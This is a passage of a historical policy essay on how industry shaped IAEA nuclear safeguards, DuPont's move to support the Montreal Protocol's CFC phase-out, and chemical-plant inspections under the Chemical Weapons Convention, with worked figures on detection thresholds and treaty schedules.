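The IAEA compares missing material with a "significant quantity", roughly enough for someone to make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. The missing 3 kg is well below that, but the plant could still have diverted plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error, so the records may show a gap when nothing was diverted, or no gap when something was. The agency must therefore state how accurate its figure is when it reports it.

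Assume that the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the year's receipts, or 5 kg here, and follows a normal distribution. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they should investigate when more than 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 kg is missing. Someone who stole 8 kg would then have about an even chance of escaping notice. The same percentage error has very different consequences in plants of other sizes:

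| Plutonium received in a year | Standard deviation | Alarm level | Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg | Maximum routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% | 600 person-days |
| 1,000 kg | 5 kg | 8.2 kg | 48% | 949 person-days |
| 8,000 kg | 40 kg | 65.8 kg | 7% | 2,683 person-days |

At the largest plant, accounting alone is almost useless against a theft of this size, since the alarm would go off 5% of the time even when nothing was missing. Operators can take stock more often, so that less material passes through the plant between counts. The IAEA also relies on seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a container or used a particular door.

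The last column comes from the committee's ceiling on inspection effort. For plants handling plutonium, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. For plants with more than 5 kg, it is at least 450 person-days. Because of the square root, eight times as much plutonium raises the ceiling less than threefold. The ceiling for a reactor is only 50 person-days. These ceilings are for planning, and a state's allowances for plants of the same class are pooled. Even so, they gave companies a fairly precise limit on how much inspection to expect, which the older rules had not done.

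### What Iraq hid

Accounting can reveal a loss only from material that the inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards on two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Al Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. Iraqi scientists there had separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested equipment for enriching it. Larger plants were elsewhere in the country.

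*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how the programme fitted into the gaps in INFCIRC/153 and how governments later tried to close them.

| Practice before 1991 | What Iraq did | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspectors saw only strategic points in declared facilities | Used neighbouring buildings at Al Tuwaitha | Access to the whole site |
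| Full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Made over 100 tonnes of ore concentrate and sent it to a secret plant | Information on uranium from the mine onwards |
| A state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to report a new plant | Built large plants without reporting them | Earlier design information |
| Exporters did not report sales of nuclear equipment | Bought centrifuge parts and special power supplies abroad | Reports on exports of listed equipment |

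Industry's demands explain the first row better than the others. Accounting began late in the fuel cycle partly to keep the system affordable, and Ungerer noted that this also spared countries that only mined uranium. The drafters left equipment out because they thought nuclear material was the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and because they expected member states to use imported equipment only in plants under safeguards.

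The IAEA also neglected powers it already had. The model agreement lets the agency request a special inspection at other locations if a state's information is inadequate. This is similar to a challenge inspection in chemical arms control, but milder, and the agency makes the request instead of a rival state. Officials came to regard such requests as confrontational, and before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one special inspection, at Romania's invitation. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) argues that the agreement always covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, and that the narrower view was a misconception.

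North Korea soon provided a test of that argument. In 1992 inspectors working under an ordinary INFCIRC/153 agreement analysed plutonium and swabs from a processing plant, and found that the country had separated plutonium several times but had admitted to doing so only once. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. The old terms were enough to expose a false declaration when the hidden work was close to a declared plant, but they would probably have been less useful in Iraq. At least one government suspected the secret enrichment site at Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have justified a special inspection without much stronger evidence.

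### The Additional Protocol

Governments agreed on a stronger system, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. It requires a state to describe its whole fuel cycle, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and can ask to visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of secret work.

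The industrial states again worried about cost and intrusion. The political scientist Oliver Meier, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, says Germany stalled and opposed some of the measures until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. The negotiators dropped a requirement to report equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. They required reports only on exports, although the IAEA had once proposed checking imports as well. They also needed the nuclear-armed states to accept some of the new duties, much as Johnson had needed to offer American plants for inspection thirty years before.

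Each state chooses whether to conclude a Protocol. By March 2009, 90 parties to the treaty had done so. Of the parties without nuclear weapons, only Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico then had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol.

### Whether the bargain was worth it

The best argument for industry's terms is that they brought in the countries that mattered most. Ungerer thought that if the committee had failed, a number of states would have found it difficult or impossible to ratify the treaty. Japan is the clearest case. During its own safeguards talks in 1974, an IAEA negotiator warned of consequences if Japan failed to ratify after the agency had made such significant concessions, and Japan ratified in 1976. By 2009, 159 states had agreements based on the model. Rosenthal and colleagues add that no state had diverted a significant amount of declared material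 under such an agreement.

But West Germany and Japan might have joined even on stricter terms. Hughes expected West Germany to sign despite its objections, because refusal would damage its moral standing and its relations with Eastern Europe. Japan depended on the United States for enriched uranium, and a 1974 Japanese government paper, now at the Wilson Center, lists a secure fuel supply as the nuclear industry's reason for joining. Firms that needed foreign fuel could not easily have stayed outside the treaty permanently. The committee may therefore have conceded more than it had to, although nobody could be sure of that in 1971, and a treaty without either country would have been much weaker.

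Applying the same terms everywhere did more harm. Japanese industry had asked for uniform rules, and states without nuclear weapons would hardly have accepted further discrimination among themselves. As a result, limits that protected the process secrets of German and Japanese fuel makers also applied in Iraq, which had no comparable commercial industry to protect. A stronger right to look beyond declared plants would have done more to expose Iraq's programme than extra measurements inside them, and it need not have opened every process step to inspectors. Industrial states later accepted such a right in the Additional Protocol, but only after Iraq's programme had given them a reason to.

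## 1974 to 1990: DuPont moves from fighting CFC controls to backing a phase-out

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and resisted most controls on them for 12 years. In September 1986 it called for a worldwide limit, and in March 1988 it called for an end to production. DuPont thus campaigned for a limit on one of its own products, whereas German and Japanese nuclear firms bargained over inspections but did not campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

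CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. Electronics firms also used them to clean circuit boards. DuPont sold its CFCs under the name Freon.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the planet's ozone. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

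Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a loose oxygen atom takes the oxygen from the chlorine monoxide, freeing the chlorine atom to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited an official estimate that unchecked depletion could cause 178 million cases of skin cancer among people born in the United States by 2075.

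In 1972, before anyone had claimed that CFCs were harmful, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of the gases, noting that the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that chlorine from CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. They also called for a boycott and ban of CFC spray cans.

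### A ban in America but not in most of Europe

DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It warned that CFC-related businesses contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. It also said in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, contrasts this promise with a trade magazine's report, two weeks later, that DuPont's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale". Another trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

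Companies that filled spray cans were the first to give up CFCs. They could switch to cheap hydrocarbon propellants or to pumps and roll-ons. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 federal agencies banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols nationwide. Canada and Sweden also restricted CFC sprays, but most of Europe did not. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

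American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the one-sided ban, according to *There's money in the air*. The ban also left them with too many plants. The price of CFCs stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The company now had a reason to want its foreign competitors to face the same limits.

### DuPont starts and then stops its search for substitutes

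DuPont spent about $70 million on substitute research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1976 it identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement for Freon, and in 1980 it patented a way to make it. HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer. They do warm the climate, however, and governments later agreed to limit them too.

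That same year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs altogether. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that the world would lose 16% of its ozone. DuPont responded by helping to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of companies that made or used CFCs.

The threat of regulation soon passed. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in expanding controls. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more to make, so customers would not buy them while CFCs remained on sale. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that the substitutes DuPont had found had little commercial value unless governments restricted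 CFCs.

### The call for a worldwide limit

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty to cooperate on ozone research that did not limit any chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Researchers had expected slow losses over many decades, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the "ozone hole".

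CFC production was also growing again, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost spray-can business. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model how continued growth would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted first.

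The Alliance announced its support for international limits in September 1986, and DuPont followed. In a letter dated 26 September, DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. But scientists could not say how much growth in emissions would be safe, so the company thought it prudent to limit them worldwide. It wanted a protocol to the Vienna Convention and asked that any further US rules be consistent with international agreements. It also mentioned "significant trade and economic equity questions", probably partly with the 1978 US aerosol ban in mind.

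DuPont admitted in the letter that it could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years if it had the necessary incentives. The EPA and environmental groups could now argue that a complete phase-out within ten years was practical, whereas DuPont would have preferred 20 to 30 years.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a cap on world production, but wanted one high enough to allow some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom worked for years in the treaty's institutions, describe ICI as obstructive even after governments had signed. DuPont would support the treaty only if US officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

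### What the Montreal Protocol required

On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It required each country to freeze its consumption of the five CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in steps.

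| Starting on | Ceiling on CFC consumption (share of 1986 level) | Highest permitted CFC production (share of 1986 level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 65% |

Countries could use the extra production only to supply developing countries or to let producers in different countries consolidate their plants. Halons were subject to a freeze from 1992 but no cuts.

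Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Under the treaty, governments multiply the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results, because some of the gases do more harm than others. This potential is the damage a tonne of the gas does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. It is 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115.

Suppose a country gives up 100 tonnes of CFC-12, the common refrigerant. This frees 100 × 1.0 = 100 weighted tonnes. The country may then use another 125 tonnes of CFC-113, the solvent that electronics firms used, because 125 × 0.8 = 100. Its total tonnage rises by 25, but the estimated damage to the ozone layer stays the same.

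The weighting therefore let governments and firms make cuts where they were easiest. For example, a hypothetical country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 would have a total of 1,400 weighted tonnes (1,000 + 400). At the 50% stage, its ceiling would be 700 weighted tonnes.

| What the electronics firms do | CFC-113 used (tonnes) | Weighted tonnes | CFC-12 left for refrigeration (tonnes) |
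|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Halve their use | 250 | 200 | 500 |
| Stop completely | 0 | 0 | 700 |

If electronics firms could easily change their methods, refrigerator makers would get more time. The treaty counted CFCs and halons separately, so cutting the use of one did not allow more use of the other.

The treaty protected firms in member states from outside competitors by restricting trade with non-members. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members. They later had to consider imports of products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Members also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it kept to the same limits.

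Exports to non-members also became less attractive. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract them when calculating its consumption. If a country made 1,000 weighted tonnes, imported none and sold 200 to a non-member, its consumption would be 800 under the old rule but 1,000 under the new one. To stay below its ceiling, it would have to give up some sales at home. A company also could not easily avoid the limits by moving production to a country outside the treaty and shipping the gas back.

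Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the gases per person could delay each step by ten years, and much of the world's remaining CFC production later moved to such countries. But DuPont's main rivals in Europe and Japan faced the same timetable as DuPont.

The treaty's verification rules also put little burden on firms. Governments reported production, imports and exports once a year, and no foreign inspectors entered the plants. CFC makers therefore had no reason to share the nuclear fuel companies' fear of industrial espionage.

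For producers, the least predictable part of the treaty was probably the procedure for changing it, because it allowed members to deepen the 50% cut. Members had to review the controls from 1990 onwards. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could order deeper cuts in the listed gases. The decision would bind every member after six months, including any that had voted against it.

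### DuPont's pledge to stop

Aircraft flying into the ozone hole in 1987 measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound in the reactions above. These measurements strongly linked the hole to chlorine, but DuPont kept its position for several more months. Early in 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its old promise to stop production if CFCs proved harmful. Heckert replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the promise, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

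On 15 March an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

DuPont announced on 24 March that it would aim for a complete phase-out of the most damaging CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company's analysis showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if governments carried out the Montreal cuts in half the time. DuPont officials said the senators' letter had not influenced them. They visited several senators that day to explain the new policy but left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

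CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, only 2% of its revenue in 1987. The company could therefore afford to lose the business, but that was equally true when it was fighting controls. DuPont did not at first say when it would stop making CFCs, though it hoped to have replacement refrigerants ready within five years. One vice-president worried that competitors would announce their own withdrawal first, and wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

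The announcement alarmed some of DuPont's customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that American factories had put CFCs into all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made the year before. These manufacturers also faced a new energy-efficiency law, which they had hoped to meet with better CFC-based insulation. Car makers said they could tolerate an orderly phase-out but that a quick one could hurt owners of older cars.

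### How CFC users made a full phase-out easier

The companies that bought CFCs had mostly stayed out of the treaty negotiations. Their decisions over the next two years showed governments which cuts were practical, and some of those decisions were not what CFC makers wanted.

Europe's spray-can manufacturers had expected to buy HCFC-22, a close relative of CFCs, from the chemical industry. HCFCs contain hydrogen, which makes them less harmful to ozone, though not harmless. But brands such as Johnson Wax began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, and the rest of the spray-can industry switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs, as American firms had done ten years earlier. As a result, the chemical companies lost that market altogether.

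The electronics industry's move away from CFCs was more surprising, because firms had called CFC-113 essential and the US military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. Chemical companies agreed that it would be especially hard to replace. DuPont had tested one promising solvent and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. In 1988 AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace CFC-113. Other manufacturers found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

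In refrigeration, by contrast, the use of ozone-depleting gases rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 tonnes in 1990. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new gas. This gave DuPont and its competitors a reason to keep HCFCs legal for as long as possible, and allies in arguing for it.

Falkner concludes from these differences that companies influenced the treaty through their choice of technology as well as their lobbying. Negotiators could not judge for themselves how fast industry could change, so they watched what firms invested in and asked industry's experts. In 1989, a UN technology panel that included such experts reported that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

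European policy changed quickly. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest CFC producer in West Germany, accepted an eventual phase-out, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end CFC use by 2000, despite the earlier reluctance of Britain and France. President Bush made a similar commitment the next day, provided safe substitutes were available. In April, Hoechst and West Germany's only other CFC producer set a target date of 1995 and urged their government to seek the same cuts across Europe.

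The members of the Protocol met in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase out the five CFCs by 2000. The Europeans had asked for 1997, but the United States and Japan preferred the later date, partly because DuPont doubted that it could finish by 1997, while Hoechst was ready to stop sooner. The London meeting also added methyl chloroform, a widely used solvent, to the controlled list despite lobbying by the chemical industry.

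Chemical companies did better on two other questions. Governments declared that HCFC use should end by 2040, or by 2020 if possible, but made neither date binding. Industrial countries also promised developing countries money and better access to substitute technology, but refused to make companies license their patents. Several Indian producers later tried to buy a licence for an HFC process. According to *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015), the patent holders offered them a licence at a very high fee, a minority share in a joint venture, or a licence that limited exports. The Indian firms rejected all three offers.

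### Whether DuPont already had substitutes

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, argues that the threat of regulation prompted the research into CFC alternatives. He calls the common account, that DuPont supported the treaty because it had a replacement ready to sell, simply wrong. In comments quoted in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, he says that the advances that proved the alternatives viable "all came after, not before, the political decision to impose 50% CFC cuts".

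In the blog post *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke argues that technology helped make the treaty possible. He cites the 1980 patent and more than 20 patent applications that DuPont filed for CFC alternatives just before and after the signing in Montreal. He also quotes an anonymous lawyer who had lobbied for a car-parts association in 1987. The lawyer recalled that car-industry lobbyists knew before the Senate vote that substitutes existed and would cost more and probably work less well.

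The two accounts are compatible, because DuPont had a promising candidate when it changed its policy but could not yet supply it commercially. In 1987 HFC-134a existed only in laboratory quantities, and nobody had begun long-term toxicity tests. An international panel of chemical experts estimated in 1988 that new compounds would take five to ten years to reach the market, and named the lack of worldwide controls on CFCs as the biggest obstacle. DuPont and ICI both opened commercial plants in 1990, sooner than the panel had thought possible.

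DuPont revived its substitute programme in 1986, then raised spending on it to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. On 24 February 1988, nine days before Heckert told the senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts, the company applied for a US patent on an improved way to make HFC-134a (Manzer, 1992, *Gas-Phase Fluorination Process*). In September it announced that it would make HFC-134a at Corpus Christi, Texas, from 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*).

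### Why DuPont changed its policy

*There's money in the air* gives the best-known explanation, that DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. The substitutes needed advanced engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so the few large companies able to make them could charge more. Customers would accept the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or a car. But they would not switch voluntarily, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

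DuPont expected to sell less gas, because some users would recycle it or find other methods. But DuPont and the EPA predicted that HFC-134a would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. If sales fell to 40% of the old tonnage, revenue at those prices would be 1.2 to 2 times what it had been. By 2015 the real price was only slightly more than double that of CFCs in the 1980s, because many other producers had entered the market. At that price, the same tonnage would bring in about 15% less revenue than before. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of the new plants, but it suggests why the business looked better in 1986 than it eventually became. Congress also imposed a tax that captured some of what producers could have gained from scarce CFCs.

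This explanation does not account for the timing. DuPont had known about HFC-134a since 1976, and its CFC profits had been poor since the late 1970s. Yet when the EPA planned wider controls in 1980, DuPont organised a lobby to resist them and then stopped its research. The prospect of profit helps explain why DuPont could accept a limit, but something else must have changed for it to do so in 1986.

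Expiring patents do not explain DuPont's change of sides, since the original CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, four decades earlier. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection, which gave companies a chance to sell newer and more profitable compounds. DuPont officials denied that patent expiry had influenced them. The patents that mattered commercially were the new ones on substitutes, and even these gave limited protection, since a rival could develop a different process for making the same chemical.

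One can also see DuPont's record as a single strategy of doing what seemed best for its shareholders at each stage. The company resisted controls until 1986, helped shape a treaty until 1988, and then developed substitutes while it continued to sell CFCs. This theory accounts for some apparent contradictions, such as why DuPont kept making CFCs for years after its pledge. (It planned to stop in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because car owners needed the gas.) However, the theory would fit almost any sequence of decisions, and it doesn't explain what changed to make supporting a limit the better choice.

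DuPont attributed its changes of position to new science, an explanation that fits its 1988 decision better than its 1986 one. When the company first called for a limit in 1986, researchers had not established what caused the ozone hole, and DuPont was still stressing that global measurements showed no lasting decline. Its scientists' modelling gave it a reason to worry about CFC growth, but much of that reasoning would have applied before the hole appeared. In March 1988, DuPont reversed its position nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Heckert's letter makes it unlikely that the company had already planned to announce a phase-out that month. One DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

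Falkner doubts that the science was enough to prompt DuPont's pledge, even then. The panel's report did not prescribe any policy, and most companies that used CFCs still defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise. DuPont's managers also expected the report to lead to stricter regulation, and Congress was already considering a bill that went beyond the treaty. Because the findings and the prospect of a stricter law came together, we cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed to the pledge.

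The threat of domestic regulation best fits the timing of the first and more important change. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the government act on ozone without waiting for scientific certainty. After the ozone hole became news, the EPA again talked of drastic cuts, and DuPont's environmental manager expected strict rules. The company had already lost business to Europe because of one American ban. Like the hypothetical firm whose preference changes once a domestic rule becomes likely enough, DuPont had more reason to want a treaty in 1986 than in 1983.

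A comparison with ICI supports this reading. Both companies had access to the same scientific papers, both had worked on substitutes in the 1970s, and both opened HFC-134a plants in 1990. If substitutes or science had been decisive, ICI should have changed its policy at about the same time as DuPont. But ICI continued to resist in 1986, when it faced much weaker pressure from its own government and still had a European spray-can market to protect. Hoechst also waited until West German politicians were demanding a near-total cut, though CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover.

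## 1977 to 1993: chemical firms help write the inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, put thousands of ordinary factories under international inspection, far more than any earlier disarmament treaty. American chemical companies had helped block the Geneva Protocol in the Senate in 1926, but the industry's main trade body supported the new ban and helped write the rules for inspecting its members' plants.

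The Convention required less of these companies than the Montreal Protocol required of DuPont, because they did not have to stop selling any of their products. They bargained mainly over what inspectors could see, as German and Japanese nuclear firms had done twenty years earlier.

### Why the ban had to reach civil plants

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, but the United States and Britain would not accept a chemical weapons treaty without them. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives one reason: armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and thought them more useful than biological ones. Governments therefore wanted evidence that others had stopped making chemical weapons.

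Evidence of chemical weapons production is hard to get. A nuclear bomb requires large, specialised plants, but a government can make nerve gas or mustard gas with equipment that any chemical company can buy. Corrosion-resistant reactors may look suspicious, but a government that cares little about safety can use standard ones and replace them when they wear out.

Chemical weapons can also be made from ordinary industrial chemicals. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction, and phosphorus trichloride, which industry makes in large quantities, can be turned into nerve agents in several. Armies used phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and by the 1990s factories were producing millions of tonnes of such gases a year for peaceful purposes.

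Because governments could not ban these chemicals outright, the Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone makes it for a permitted use and in a quantity that suits that use. This "general-purpose criterion" covers even agents that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors cannot tell from it where to look, so the negotiators also drew up lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine which plants must report and admit inspectors.

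### How the industry joined the talks

The Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a global ban in 1978, while American and Soviet officials were privately discussing one. For years this support committed the association to little, because the two governments could not agree on verification. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty under which inspectors could go anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union rejected this as too intrusive and as a threat to peaceful economic activity. In 1987 it accepted inspections on its territory, including challenge inspections that it could not refuse.

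In *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) concludes that political change in the Soviet Union was critical to the outcome, more so than the widespread wish for a compromise. The change also seems to have prompted the chemical industry to act. Bernauer dates the industry's interest in the negotiations to 1986–87, when a treaty suddenly became achievable.

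On 12 October 1987 the Association announced that it would work for the treaty. It urged the US government to protect confidential business information, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civil industry, and warned that no routine system could be foolproof. Trade bodies in Western Europe and Japan expressed similar views.

The Association also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met regularly with US officials. From 1987, industry experts also met the negotiators in Geneva. In June 1989, representatives from the United States, Canada, Australia, Western Europe and Japan spent several days there meeting with one another and with national delegations. The Pugwash movement, an association of scientists concerned with arms control, gave companies and diplomats another place to talk.

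Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who chaired the Work Group, later said it had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed. He was praising his own group's work, but the Office of Technology Assessment also credits industry experts with helping to shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

### The Canberra conference

In March 1989 Australia and the United States proposed a conference on the trade in chemicals and equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons. Iraq had used such weapons in its war with Iran, and Western governments had responded with export controls, coordinated through the Australia Group. Many developing countries considered the controls discriminatory. Some seemed likely to boycott the conference, so its organisers made the treaty the main subject instead.

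The conference met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September and brought together 66 states and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. For the first time, the industry collectively pledged to work with governments for a global ban. It also called for a treaty that protected "the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals", which developing countries also wanted.

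The industry agreed to set up a permanent international forum to give the Geneva negotiators practical advice. The Chemical Manufacturers Association announced a voluntary programme under which 175 American firms would review their export procedures and report suspicious orders to the government.

### What the trial inspections found

Many countries tested the draft inspection rules in working plants. Australia and the Netherlands held early trials before the Soviet Union formally proposed a wider programme in February 1988. Eighteen countries had reported results by the end of 1989, and by 1993 governments had held more than 200 trials at government and private sites.

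The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. The plant made dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a commercial chemical that can also be used to make nerve agent. The company put its costs at $10,000, for 100 hours of staff time. Industry representatives doubted that this figure was a good guide to the cost of real inspections, which would involve foreigners and probably different procedures.

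In March 1990 an Alcolac plant in Baltimore that made thiodiglycol hosted a rehearsal of the full inspection process, which included a declaration, a first visit, a written agreement on access and a later inspection. That September a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana hosted a trial challenge inspection with managed access.

The trials in various countries exposed several weaknesses in the draft:

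- Inspectors could not easily tell which part of a site to inspect when a company used the same equipment for many products.
- They lacked fully developed portable instruments.
- The draft did not explain how to settle disputes or resolve anomalies during a visit.

They also suggested ways to make inspections less burdensome. A careful audit of a plant's records could reduce the need for chemical samples, which may reveal how a process works. Japan proposed that inspectors work in steps and leave early if they found nothing wrong. In June 1989 West Germany tested short checks meant for randomly chosen plants. It reported that a few hours were enough to show, with a high degree of certainty, that no forbidden activity had taken place.

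The US Defense Department gave the highest cost estimates. It thought that preparing a large site with very secret work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft, for inspection could cost $200,000 to $500,000. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that these figures were too high because they included one-time purchases and probably assumed too many staff.

### The schedules and their thresholds

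The final treaty puts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are as weapons or weapon ingredients and how widely industry uses them. A fourth class covers most other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, except pure hydrocarbons and explosives.

| Class | Examples | A plant must declare if it handles more than (per year) | Routine inspections begin above (per year) | Notice of inspection | Longest routine inspection |
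|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, DMMP | 1 tonne for most ingredients; 1 kg or 100 kg for toxic agents | 10 tonnes for most ingredients; 10 kg or 1 tonne for toxic agents | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many plastics and pesticide ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

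Drug companies had an interest in Schedule 1 because it includes nitrogen mustard, which doctors use to treat cancer. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted each country to make Schedule 1 chemicals at only one small, supervised site. The United States objected that this would interfere with medical research. The compromise limits each country to one tonne of these chemicals in total, but lets laboratories make up to 10 kg each a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year do not have to report it.

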